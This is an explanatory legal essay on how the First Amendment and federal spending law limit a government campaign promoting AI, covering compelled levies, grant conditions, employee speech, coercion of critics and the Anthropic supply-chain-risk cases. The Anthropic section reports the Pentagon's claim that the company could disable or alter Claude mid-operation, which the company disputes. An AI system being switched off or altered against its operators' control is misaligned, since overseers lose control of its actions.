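United Foods, a Tennessee company, refused to pay a levy of up to one cent a pound on fresh mushrooms. It wanted to tell shoppers that its own mushrooms were better, but the levy paid for advertisements that praised mushrooms in general. In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the company by six votes to three. The Court noted that mushroom growers competed freely and that nearly all the money went to advertising. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the Court had never upheld a forced subsidy in a program whose main object was speech.

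Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, could not see why a program that also controls growers' prices and output should be constitutional when one that only collects money for advertising, and so leaves growers freer, is not. He also cited a hearing at which Congress had learned that some shoppers were afraid mushrooms were unsafe to eat, and that voluntary promotion had failed because growers who did not pay benefited anyway. Both arguments would probably come up again at a hearing on an AI levy. Breyer is persuasive on the economics, but his approach would let Congress make any industry pay for its own promotion merely by calling the promotion regulation.

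Suppose Congress charged AI developers a small percentage of their American revenue and gave the money to an industry council for advertisements. The developers set their own prices, compete hard and have no general antitrust exemption, so like the mushroom growers they would probably win a First Amendment challenge. Congress could try to make their situation more like that of the fruit growers in *Glickman* by adding a real regulatory system, with licenses and inspections, in which advertising was a minor part. But *Glickman* relied on *Abood* (1977), a decision about union fees that the Court overruled in *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), so it is an unsafe basis for a new levy.

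The safer model is the beef program, under which the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a levy on one industry to pay for the government's own speech. An AI levy on that model would need these features:

- Congress would impose the levy and write the basic message into the statute, since the department cannot tax anyone on its own authority.
- The Secretary of Commerce would approve every advertisement and keep a record of the changes. United Foods had argued that the official review of mushroom advertising was a formality, and an AI company would argue the same.
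- The levy would fall on all developers above some neutral size. A charge aimed at the companies that had warned about AI would be a penalty for their opinions.
- The advertisements would name the government as the speaker and leave the companies out, because the ranchers' complaint about their tagline might succeed with better evidence.
- Every company would stay free to advertise the opposite view with the rest of its money.

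On this model, a company could find itself paying for a campaign against its own warnings and have no First Amendment claim.

### Groups that take federal grants

A department that pays a library to run AI workshops can require that the money be spent on the workshops, and it can choose the topics and supply the slides. It has much less power over the library's opinions and other activities. The main case on this subject concerned funding for AIDS relief.

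A 2003 law attached two conditions to money for groups fighting HIV abroad. The groups could not use the money to promote prostitution or its legalization, and they had to have a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Several groups challenged the policy requirement, partly because they worked with prostitutes to prevent infection and feared losing their trust. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the requirement 6–2. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government was making groups "pledge allegiance" to its policy.

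Roberts distinguished conditions that define what a program pays for from conditions that use the program's money to control speech outside it, though he acknowledged that the line is hard to draw. The government could ban spending federal money to promote prostitution, but it could not require groups to adopt the policy, because a group cannot hold a belief for the length of a federal project and then contradict it on its own time without looking like a hypocrite.

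Justice Antonin Scalia thought the government was only choosing suitable partners. A federal program to encourage healthy eating, he wrote, need not hire the American Gourmet Society, which has nothing against healthy food but does not insist on it. The example is good and would also apply to a department looking for people to teach the benefits of AI. Roberts replied that this condition kept binding groups after the government had chosen them. A grant officer can therefore prefer an applicant with a record of good workshops, which will often mean choosing one that likes AI, but should not ask the applicant to sign a statement that AI is safe.

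In 2020 the same groups returned to the Court on behalf of their legally separate foreign affiliates and lost, because foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. American officials promoting AI overseas could therefore demand a pledge from a foreign partner that they could not demand from an American one.

### The order against NPR and PBS

In May 2025 the president told every federal agency to stop funding National Public Radio (NPR) and the Public Broadcasting Service (PBS) because he considered their news coverage biased. The next day the National Endowment for the Arts ended two NPR grants for literary and music programming. The Education Department ended a $78 million grant for children's programs that PBS shared. Both broadcasters sued, leading to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's decision in *National Public Radio, Inc. v. Trump* (2026).

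The government conceded that the president's order rested on the broadcasters' viewpoint. It argued that declining to pay for speech is different from punishing it, citing *Rust v. Sullivan*, the case about federally funded clinics and abortion advice. Judge Randolph Moss agreed that the government may fund its own message and may pick programs that favor one side. But the rules in *Rust* set the limits of a single program, while this order covered every federal program, whatever the money was for. It also named two speakers and left their competitors free to apply. The government could not explain why a complaint about political reporting should disqualify NPR's music programming from an arts grant.

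Moss also set out four questions for less extreme cases: whether the condition is proportionate to the money, whether the recipient can keep its federally funded work separate from the rest, whether the condition applies to every applicant or only to some, and whether it serves a legitimate purpose of the program. Someone reviewing a grant agreement for an AI campaign could use these questions as a checklist.

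Judge Moss barred the agencies from carrying out the funding ban on March 31, 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Public Radio, Inc. v. Trump* records a partial final judgment on April 23, and the government did not appeal, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *National Public Radio v. Trump & Public Broadcasting System v. Trump*. The broadcasters' victory was limited. Congress had already withdrawn funding for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which passed most federal support to public stations, and the corporation dissolved in February. Agencies may still reject an NPR application on its merits. Moss also left open a part of the order that told agencies bound by existing grants to look for violations of their terms.

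The Commerce Department may leave a broadcaster out of the AI campaign because its audience is too small or too old, but it may not cancel the broadcaster's unrelated grants because of a hostile documentary about AI.

### Federal employees

The government has the most power over its own staff. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), which concerned a prosecutor's memo to his supervisors, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect public employees from discipline by their employer for what they say as part of their official duties, because they are not speaking as citizens. The Commerce Department can tell a press officer who privately fears AI to write a favorable press release about it, and can fire her if she refuses.

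The government's power to make its employees carry its message has limits, and the Education Department exceeded them during the shutdown that began on October 1, 2025. The department had given staff on unpaid furlough a neutral text for their automatic email replies. Once the shutdown began, it replaced their replies with one that blamed "Democrat Senators" in the first person, as if each employee had written it. Most of them had lost access to their accounts. One who still had access restored the neutral text, but the department's version came back. After the employees' union sued, the department changed "I am currently in furlough status" to "The Department employee you have contacted" but still blamed the senators.

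In *American Federation of Government Employees v. U.S. Department of Education* (2025), Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the revised message was compelled speech. The government first argued that the message was its own speech under the tests from the monument and license plate cases, but later dropped the argument. Those tests help decide whether the government may refuse other people's messages, whereas the employees complained that the government had presented its own message as theirs.

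Cooper asked who readers would think was speaking. The reply carried the employee's name and address, people usually write their own out-of-office messages, and the employees had no way to disown this one. He then asked whether the message was part of their job. Setting an automatic reply was, but commenting on who caused the shutdown was not, and he refused to define the duty so broadly that it covered any words the department chose to insert. Finally, he weighed the employees' interest in staying silent against the department's interest as an employer. He wrote that public servants do not sign up to be "a billboard for any given administration's partisan views", and he found nothing on the department's side.

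The judge ordered the department to remove the language and permanently barred it from adding partisan messages to the replies of staff on furlough or administrative leave. AEI's *First Amendment Lessons from the Shutdown About Government-Compelled Political Expression* (2026) notes that the shutdown lasted 43 days. The order therefore had little time to take effect. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *American Federation of Government Employees v. U.S. Department of Education* showed no appeal as of July 2026.

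The ruling would not protect a web technician told to post "AI is safe" on an agency's home page. Cooper discussed a similar example, a shutdown banner, and doubted that the technician would have a case, because no visitor would take the banner for the technician's opinion. An order to add "AI is safe and will create jobs" to every employee's email signature is a harder case. The message would appear under each person's name, and very few of them are employed to promote AI. But it blames no party, and an agency has a more legitimate interest in explaining its policy than in attacking senators. The employees would probably have the better argument, since the press office could publish the same sentence without them, but one trial judge's ruling about partisan messages does not settle the question.

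The State Department's instruction to write "super intelligence" in official emails is easier to defend. Managers ordinarily choose the vocabulary of official business, and using an employer's term does not commit an employee to an opinion about the technology.

### Notices that companies must display

Governments often make sellers print facts they would rather leave out. The leading case is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients harmed by a contraceptive device would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the missing information. Under the ruling, a state may compel "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a seller's own service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly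 burdensome. Most ordinary product labels pass this lenient test.

*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018) shows the limits of the lenient test. California required licensed pregnancy centers, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The notice was accurate, but the Court declined, five to four, to apply the lenient test, because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own and because abortion is a controversial topic. California also required unlicensed centers to disclose that they had no license. The Court blocked that rule as well, finding the state's reasons hypothetical and the burden too great. A center's "Choose Life" billboard, for example, would have needed a 29-word statement, in as many as 13 languages in some places.

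Courts still disagree about what makes a disclosure controversial. One federal appeals court struck down a rule that made companies describe some products as not "conflict free", partly because the phrase, which refers to minerals from the war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, implied moral blame. In 2024, another upheld graphic health warnings on cigarette packs, reasoning that a factual warning can be upsetting without being controversial.

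"You are chatting with a machine" would be an easy case under *Zauderer*, because it is a plain fact about the company's own product that prevents a common mistake. "This chatbot can give wrong medical doses" would probably qualify if there was good evidence of such errors. "AI is safe" would not qualify, because it is too vague to count as purely factual and takes a side in a current political dispute. It also covers all AI systems, including competitors' products that the company knows nothing about. It would not correct any deception by the seller, and it might mislead a customer into trusting an answer that needed checking.

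A mandatory label reading "AI may end humanity" would fail the *Zauderer* test for most of the same reasons. Courts would then demand a far stronger justification and ask why the government could not deliver the message itself. The majority in *NIFLA* pointed out that California could have run its own public information campaign instead of requiring clinics to deliver its message. Officials who want to promote AI or warn about it could do the same.

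### Who may refuse to join the example campaign

The department can hire almost anyone willing to take the work. Creators, actors and advertising agencies may accept a script they do not believe, as they do in commercial advertising. Nurses' associations and AI companies may lend their names. Each must be free to refuse without losing something unrelated, such as another federal contract.

Television stations may sell the department airtime or refuse to. Congress could not make newspapers print the advertisements, because in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) the Supreme Court struck down a law that made papers print candidates' replies to criticism. Broadcasters have somewhat weaker protection. In 1969 the Court upheld rules that made stations give airtime to people they had attacked, reasoning that viewers would hear more sides. A rule that forced stations to air only the government's side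 could hardly rest on that reasoning. The Public Broadcasting Act also protects public stations by forbidding federal agencies to direct or control educational broadcasting.

Schools may decline the classroom materials. The Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that the federal government cannot order state and local officials to run a federal program, so the department has to persuade each school system or offer it a grant. If a district accepts, it can generally require its teachers to use the lesson. A teacher who thinks the lesson is one-sided may still have to teach it, but the district would have a weak legal case for making her tell the class that she believes it. University professors have a stronger claim to refuse. In *Garcetti*, the Court left open how its rule applies to teaching and scholarship, and in 2021 a federal appeals court let a professor sue over a rule requiring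 him to use students' preferred pronouns.

A department can require its communications staff to deliver its message. It can also tell a staff economist to check the figures in an advertisement, even if she has written that the evidence on jobs is mixed. But it should not put her name on a claim that AI will create jobs unless she agrees.

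## What officials may say and do about critics of AI

The Commerce Department may argue with people who say that AI is dangerous. Its freedom to speak for itself covers replies as well as advertisements, so a press officer may call a critic's video wrong, post the department's own figures underneath it and accuse the critic of scaring people for money. The critic has no constitutional right to a polite or fair answer. The First Amendment restrains officials when they use their power, or threaten to use it, to stop people from talking. Courts treat an official's statement as coercion when a reasonable person would hear it as a threat of punishment. In the leading cases, officials threatened someone other than the speaker.

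### Threats to the people a speaker depends on

In the 1950s Rhode Island created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, which wrote to book and magazine wholesalers about titles it thought unfit for readers under 18, including *Peyton Place*. The commission could not ban a book or fine anybody. In its letters it thanked wholesalers in advance for their cooperation, but also mentioned that it recommended obscenity prosecutions to the attorney general and gave its lists to the police. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what the wholesaler had done. The wholesaler who handled Bantam's paperbacks in most of the state stopped selling the listed titles and sent back his copies.

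In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one for Bantam and three other publishers, rejecting the state's defense that it had only given advice. Justice William Brennan wrote that people do not lightly disregard public officers' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The publishers could sue even though the threats had gone to their wholesaler, and it did not matter that he had technically been free to refuse.

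*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same rule to a regulator with far more power. Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that supervises insurers and banks. After a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, she published letters urging companies to reconsider their ties to the NRA. According to the NRA, she had also privately told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that her agency would be less interested in the company's infractions if it stopped insuring gun groups.

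All nine justices held that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Vullo could prosecute illegal insurance and denounce the NRA as forcefully as she liked, but she could not offer insurers leniency for dropping a group whose views she disliked. The NRA gained little from winning. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because it had not been clear in 2018 that the law prohibited what she was accused of doing.

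The justices used four factors that lower courts had developed to tell persuasion from coercion. No single factor decides a case.

- **Wording and tone.** A message that reads like an order is more suspect than one that makes an argument.
- **Power over the recipient.** People find it harder to ignore an official who can take away their license.
- **How the recipient took it.** The NRA alleged that its insurance broker dropped it for fear of losing the right to do business in New York.
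- **Mention of consequences.** Officials need not spell these out. An offer to overlook a violation counts, because it implies that the official will pursue the violation otherwise.

The Commerce Department has considerable power over the AI industry because one of its bureaus licenses exports of advanced chips. Suppose an illustrator who lost her work to AI posts a popular video disputing the example campaign's claim about jobs.

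| What a department official does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Posts that the video is wrong and links to the department's figures | Lawful |
| Tells the video platform that the post breaks the platform's own rules | Probably lawful, depending on tone and on what else the official has asked for |
| Sends the same message and mentions the parent company's pending export license | Coercion |
| Offers a chipmaker a faster license if it stops sponsoring the illustrator's talks | Coercion, and very close to *Vullo* |
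| Rejects the illustrator's unrelated grant application because of the video | Retaliation, if she can prove the reason |

### Why *Murthy* makes these cases hard to bring

Even when officials have made threats, a critic who sues must show that the threats harmed her. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued dozens of federal officials who had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. White House staff had sent angry messages to Facebook, and officials had publicly discussed changing the law that shields platforms from lawsuits. Six justices held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, so the Court did not decide whether any of this was coercion.

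Justice Amy Coney Barrett gave two main reasons. First, the platforms had their own motives for removing such posts and had begun doing so before much of the pressure, so each plaintiff had to show that a particular official's pressure led a particular platform to restrict her posts on that topic. Second, the plaintiffs wanted an injunction, which addresses future harm, and they had not shown that the same thing was likely to happen again, since most of the contacts had tapered off by the time they sued. The Court also rejected the theory that anyone who wants to hear a silenced speaker may sue, because it would let almost every user sue.

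Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two others, thought one plaintiff, the health activist Jill Hines, had shown enough. He warned that officials would learn from the decision that a coercive campaign may succeed if they carry it out "with enough sophistication".

Someone who believes that officials quieted her warnings about AI would have an even harder time than Hines. Several of the largest platforms belong to companies that build AI, so a platform could plausibly say it had its own reasons to play down her videos. She would need the emails between the officials and the platform, which she usually could not get unless her suit survived a motion to dismiss. If the officials were federal, she would also have to show a continuing danger of suppression, because in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Court refused to let people sue federal officers for damages over First Amendment retaliation. A civil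 rights statute allows such suits against state officials like Vullo.

The *Murthy* case went back to Louisiana, where the trial judge let the plaintiffs look for better evidence of standing. In March 2026 the Trump administration, which had denounced its predecessor's conduct, agreed to a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The decree bars the surgeon general and the federal disease and cybersecurity agencies, for ten years, from threatening platforms with punishment to get the plaintiffs' lawful posts taken down. It protects only the plaintiffs and does not bind the Commerce Department, so it does not help critics of AI.

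### Retaliation against the speaker

Retaliation law covers officials who punish the speaker directly. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the usual test in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The plaintiff must show that she engaged in protected speech, that the government took action against her that would deter a person of ordinary firmness from continuing to speak, and that her speech was a substantial motive for that action. The government can still win by proving that it would have, not merely could have, done the same thing without the speech.

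In coercion cases, the parties usually argue about whether the intermediary perceived a threat and acted on it. In retaliation cases, the government has often admitted the act, so the parties usually argue about why the government did it. A critic who is a federal employee or contractor has somewhat weaker protection, because courts weigh her speech against the government's interest in running its operations well.

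Harsh words from an official rarely count as punishment. In *Houston Community College System v. Wilson* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously held that an elected college trustee could not sue over a formal reprimand by his fellow trustees. The justices noted that the reprimand was itself speech, but they limited the ruling to elected members of the same body. Libel law also offers critics little help, because federal officials are generally immune from defamation suits over what they say as part of their jobs, and the United States has not agreed to be sued in their place.

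### Effective altruism and Dario Amodei

The September 2026 attacks on AI critics were much harsher than a college reprimand. Apart from the president's "hoax" posts, officials focused on effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work. Scribner reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian".

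The president's allies also singled out Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, described a memo that circulated in the White House that month, written by a political adviser who does not work there. The adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline", named Amodei and his sister Daniela among the builders of its network, and accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families". Amodei says he is not a member of the movement. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also called for slower development, but the president's allies considered Amodei an easier target because of his politics.

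None of this was coercion by itself. The officials named no penalty and asked nobody to drop Anthropic or to stop funding safety research. If one of them had told a foundation that its tax status depended on ending grants to effective altruists, the case would resemble *Vullo*. The officials' power is the factor that favors Amodei. Curi and Caputo noted that continued attacks worried investors while Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, and those investors knew that the administration had already acted against the company once. Michael had written the memorandum used to justify that action.

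### The Department of War's case against Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had long been a satisfied customer of Anthropic. According to Lin's order, it granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. That fall the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind.

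On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military contracts. He might instead declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

The next day the president ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic" and denounced the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". He signed the formal designation on March 3.

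Michael gave the security rationale in a four-page memorandum, writing that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of the company's red lines. He objected that the company wanted a say in operational decisions. In a later declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had stated in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche's broader argument that military control belongs to the commander in chief and the department, not to a technology company.

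A general has good reason to avoid a supplier who might object in the middle of a battle, but undisputed evidence in the litigation undercut much of Michael's technical argument. Anthropic showed the court that it cannot see the military's prompts, that it cannot alter or shut down a model it has delivered, and that the department tests each new model before using it. The government then relied instead on the risk that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model before delivery.

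Anthropic claimed that the security argument was a pretext for punishing its public advocacy. It sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes.

### Two courts, two answers

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, 2026, relying heavily on the officials' own words. Michael had written that Anthropic's risk level rose partly because it engaged "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nobody in the government had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, although the restrictions had been in place for two years. Hegseth had been ready to call the company essential to national security days before he called it a threat. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

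Lin also thought the penalties went far beyond what a lost contract would explain. The president's order covered agencies with no military role, and Hegseth's covered private business unrelated to defense. She saw this as an attempt to make an example of Anthropic. Thirty-eight people working at major AI companies had told her that such penalties would chill professional debate about the technology's risks. At the hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and he would not answer yes or no.

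The Commerce Department was among the agencies that lost on the First Amendment claim, because some of its offices had removed Anthropic's products in March. Lin left the government free to choose other AI suppliers by lawful means.

Less than a month later, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way, two to one, in a case about a narrower action. It found "ample support" for excluding Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain under a 2018 procurement law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's First Amendment reasoning. Judge Gregory Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion.

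Katsas relied on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had hired it anyway. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only after he refused the contract term. Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's insults because the post containing them also described the company's conduct as "how not to do business" with the Pentagon. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she found that the statute did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not reach the First Amendment question.

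The two judges disagreed mainly about February 26, when Amodei rejected a contract term and criticized the government in the same statement. Katsas has the better argument about the narrow exclusion, since almost any buyer would drop a supplier that refused a term it considered essential. But his chronology alone does not explain why Michael treated hostile press coverage as a security risk. Lin has the better argument about the president's order and the ban on contractors, because a disagreement over weapons does not explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude.

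Thayer (2026), of the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Thayer had filed a brief for the government in the Washington case. His objection supports changing suppliers but does little to justify the wider boycott.

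Neither case is over. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear its case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argued that the panel's decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

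Until a higher court rules, a government supplier that criticizes official AI policy cannot be sure of much protection once a contract dispute is under way. A critic that sells nothing to the government is in a better position, because officials could not cite a contract term against it.

### Should officials answer critics at all?

Some scholars think governments have a duty to answer harmful or false speech because they may not ban it. The political theorist Corey Brettschneider argued in *When the State Speaks, What Should It Say?* (2012) that a democracy that protects racist speech should also argue against it. But the duty he describes is to defend equal citizenship, and a forecast about jobs or catastrophe is a different kind of claim. Officials can more easily justify correcting a false story that a chatbot has poisoned a town's water than declaring that AI will never be dangerous.

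Greene (2022), in *Government Counterspeech*, accepts that officials may reply to misinformation but worries about the methods. He imagines a government in a pandemic that moves by steps from publishing its evidence on masks, to paying influencers to share it, to hiring a firm whose bots insult skeptics and bait them into breaking platform rules so that it can report them. Government speech doctrine, read literally, might permit all of this. He proposes six considerations instead:

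- the purpose of the speech;
- how well officials keep it apart from their private opinions;
- whether they are open about its source;
- whether people can get information elsewhere;
- its effect on elections;
- whether it targets particular people or groups.

Greene admits that judges might find such a list unmanageable, but officials could use it themselves. By his standards, the Pentagon's post about effective altruism was open about its source, but it attacked a group and came less than two months before the midterm elections. The White House memo was worse because it was internal and aimed partly at one man.

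In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona law that gave publicly funded candidates extra money when their privately funded opponents spent more, holding that it burdened the opponents' speech. Greene thinks the decision seems to imply that government may not spend money to counter identified private speakers. That reading would be hard to reconcile with the government speech cases, and an agency replying to critics in its own name is different from one subsidizing their rivals. But if the Commerce Department gave a pro-AI group a dollar for every dollar that a critical group spent, the critics could reasonably cite the decision.

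Schiller (2025), in *Covert Coercion*, is more pessimistic. She argues that the government can defend pressure on speakers as its own speech, and that the line between persuasion and coercion is too vague to prevent such pressure when few people can see what officials said. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring agencies to publish their requests to platforms, sponsors and employers about people who criticize government policy, except in criminal investigations. The department could publish its requests for the example campaign without waiting for a law. It could also answer the illustrator's claim about jobs without naming her, which would spare her the abuse that often follows when a federal account criticizes a private person.

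## Whether public money may pay for the campaign

Federal spending law restricts the Commerce Department's campaign more than the First Amendment does. The Free Speech Clause wouldn't bar the campaign no matter how one-sided the ads were, even if viewers mistook who was speaking. But under the Constitution an agency can spend only money that Congress has appropriated, and Congress specifies what that money may and may not be used for. Some of the prohibitions concern publicity, and they can make the spending illegal if the ads hide their sponsor. In October 2026 two federal judges found that the Trump administration had probably misspent public money on a television campaign with a $20 million budget, the same as the example campaign's.

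### Finding an appropriation

A federal statute requires agencies to apply appropriations "only to the objects for which the appropriations were made". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor that advises Congress on whether agencies spent money lawfully, interprets this to allow advertising without its own budget line if the advertisements have a reasonable connection to a purpose Congress has funded, no other law forbids them, and Congress has not set money aside for them elsewhere.

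The Commerce Department's founding statute is unusually helpful because it gives the department a duty to "foster, promote, and develop" the country's commerce and manufacturing. Its lawyers could argue that advertising AI promotes an industry. That argument is decent for the claim about jobs but poor for the claim about safety, since the duty to promote commerce does not include vouching for products. The lawyers would also have to identify an account that can fund the ads, and they could not use money set aside for other purposes, such as weather satellites. S. 1699 or H.R. 7151 would give the department clearer authority for consumer education if either became law, though the Senate bill provides no new money.

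### The propaganda rider

In 1951 Congress adopted a spending bill amendment by Representative Lawrence Smith of Wisconsin, who wanted to stop federal officials from campaigning at public expense for national health insurance. Congress has kept some version of it in its spending laws since. The current clause, known as the propaganda rider, bars agencies from using appropriated money, "directly or indirectly, including by private contractor", for "publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States not heretofore authorized by the Congress".

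Congress has never defined "publicity" or "propaganda". Taken literally, the words would forbid most of what a press office does, and GAO has never taken them literally. It accepts that agencies must explain their programs and may defend their policies. It objects to three kinds of material:

- **Self-aggrandizement:** publicity meant to impress people with the importance of the agency or its officials.
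- **Purely partisan material:** messages that serve a party or candidate and have no real connection to the agency's official work.
- **Covert propaganda:** material that the agency made or paid for, whose source it hides from the audience.

GAO gives agencies considerable leeway on the first two. In March 2004 it reviewed a flyer and advertisements about a new Medicare drug benefit, which Democrats in Congress considered election-year publicity for President George W. Bush. GAO criticized the materials for omitting information older people would want, but found no violation because they publicized a program rather than praising the health department, had a connection to the department's work and named their source. An advertisement can therefore be one-sided without violating the rider. The example campaign's spots would be misleading because they omit the conditions on its jobs forecast,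 but GAO would probably not call them propaganda.

GAO did find a partisan violation the next year. The Education Department had hired the public relations firm Ketchum to score news coverage of the No Child Left Behind Act, the president's school reform law, partly on whether stories portrayed the Republican Party as committed to education. GAO ruled that an agency may not buy that information. The Commerce Department may pay for a poll on whether people trust AI, but it should leave out any question about which party they trust to handle it.

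### Hidden sponsors

GAO's best-known propaganda rulings concern material that conceals its government source. In 1986 it objected when the Small Business Administration sent newspapers editorials to print as their own, which favored moving the agency into the Commerce Department. The editors knew the agency had written them, but readers would not have.

GAO used the same reasoning in its May 2004 decision on the Medicare video news releases. The health department had sent television stations finished news segments about the drug benefit, with a script for the local anchor to read as an introduction. A public relations consultant narrated the English version and signed off, "In Washington, I'm Karen Ryan reporting." At least 40 stations broadcast some or all of the material. The department argued that such releases were common in the industry and that every station knew where the segments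 came from. GAO answered that the intended audience was the viewers, who had no way to tell that the government had produced the segments.

The Education Department's arrangement with Armstrong Williams, a conservative commentator with a syndicated television show, was closer to hiring an online creator. Through Ketchum, the department agreed to pay his company about $240,000 for him to produce advertisements and comment regularly on No Child Left Behind during his broadcasts. Williams said he believed in the law anyway, which was probably true. In September 2005 GAO found that the arrangement was covert propaganda because the department had paid for his commentary without making sure his audience knew. In 2006 he agreed to repay $34,000 to settle a Justice Department inquiry into his billing.

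By 2015 the same problem had appeared on social media. To promote a disputed rule on which streams and wetlands federal law protects, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used Thunderclap, a service that posted one message at the same time from the accounts of everyone who had signed up. About 980 people signed up, and their message, which could have reached 1.8 million others, began "Clean water is important to me." The campaign's page showed that the EPA had written the message, but the posts did not, so GAO again found covert propaganda. The EPA objected that it had never hidden its role and had only used an ordinary tool for sharing.

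GAO did not object to the EPA's other hashtag campaigns for the same rule, which were at least as one-sided, because the EPA posted from its own accounts. Under the decision, an agency that pays a salaried employee to write a post has also spent appropriated money, even if posting is free.

### The Justice Department's narrower reading

The Justice Department disagreed with GAO about the video news releases. In March 2005 Steven Bradbury, who led the department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote that the rider does not apply when a message advocates no particular viewpoint. On this reading, an agency may supply a factual report about its own program without telling viewers that the agency is the source. The White House budget office sent the opinion to agencies and reminded them to follow the Justice Department and not GAO, which works for Congress.

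Bradbury's argument is partly persuasive, because "propaganda" ordinarily suggests advocacy and telling people about a new benefit is part of a health department's job. But the rider also covers "publicity", and an agency can do a lot of advocacy by choosing which facts to present. The Commerce Department could, for example, send stations an unsigned and entirely accurate segment about a hospital where AI had cut the time nurses spend on paperwork. Bradbury would presumably allow the segment and GAO would not. A viewer who knew the source might reasonably wonder about the hospitals where the software had failed.

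Congress largely sided with GAO. In May 2005 it barred agencies from producing any "prepackaged news story" without a clear notice, in the text or audio, that the government had prepared or paid for it. Later spending laws continued the ban. The notice requirement does not clearly cover a cooking channel's video, so the disagreement could recur over creators' videos. The disagreement would matter less for the example campaign, since "AI is safe and will create jobs" is advocacy on any reading.

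Federal communications law separately requires stations to announce who paid for what they broadcast. In 2007 the Federal Communications Commission proposed fines against two broadcasters that had aired Williams's commentary without that announcement. The requirement does not cover a video on a creator's own channel.

### Lobbying and publicity experts

The Anti-Lobbying Act (18 U.S.C. 1913) forbids using appropriated money, without express authorization, for advertisements or other devices meant to influence a member of Congress on legislation. Congress passed it in 1919 as a criminal law. In 2002 Congress replaced the criminal penalties with civil ones and extended the ban to cover attempts to influence officials of "any government", on policy as well as legislation.

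The Justice Department enforces the act and interprets it narrowly. Under its guidance, officials may lobby Congress directly and argue for a bill in speeches. On this reading, the act mainly prohibits substantial "grass roots" campaigns that use public money to get citizens to press their representatives. The department based its rough threshold for "substantial," about $50,000 in 1989 dollars, on the cost of the campaign that provoked Congress to pass the act in 1919. The department is not known to have prosecuted anyone during the 83 years when the act allowed prosecution.

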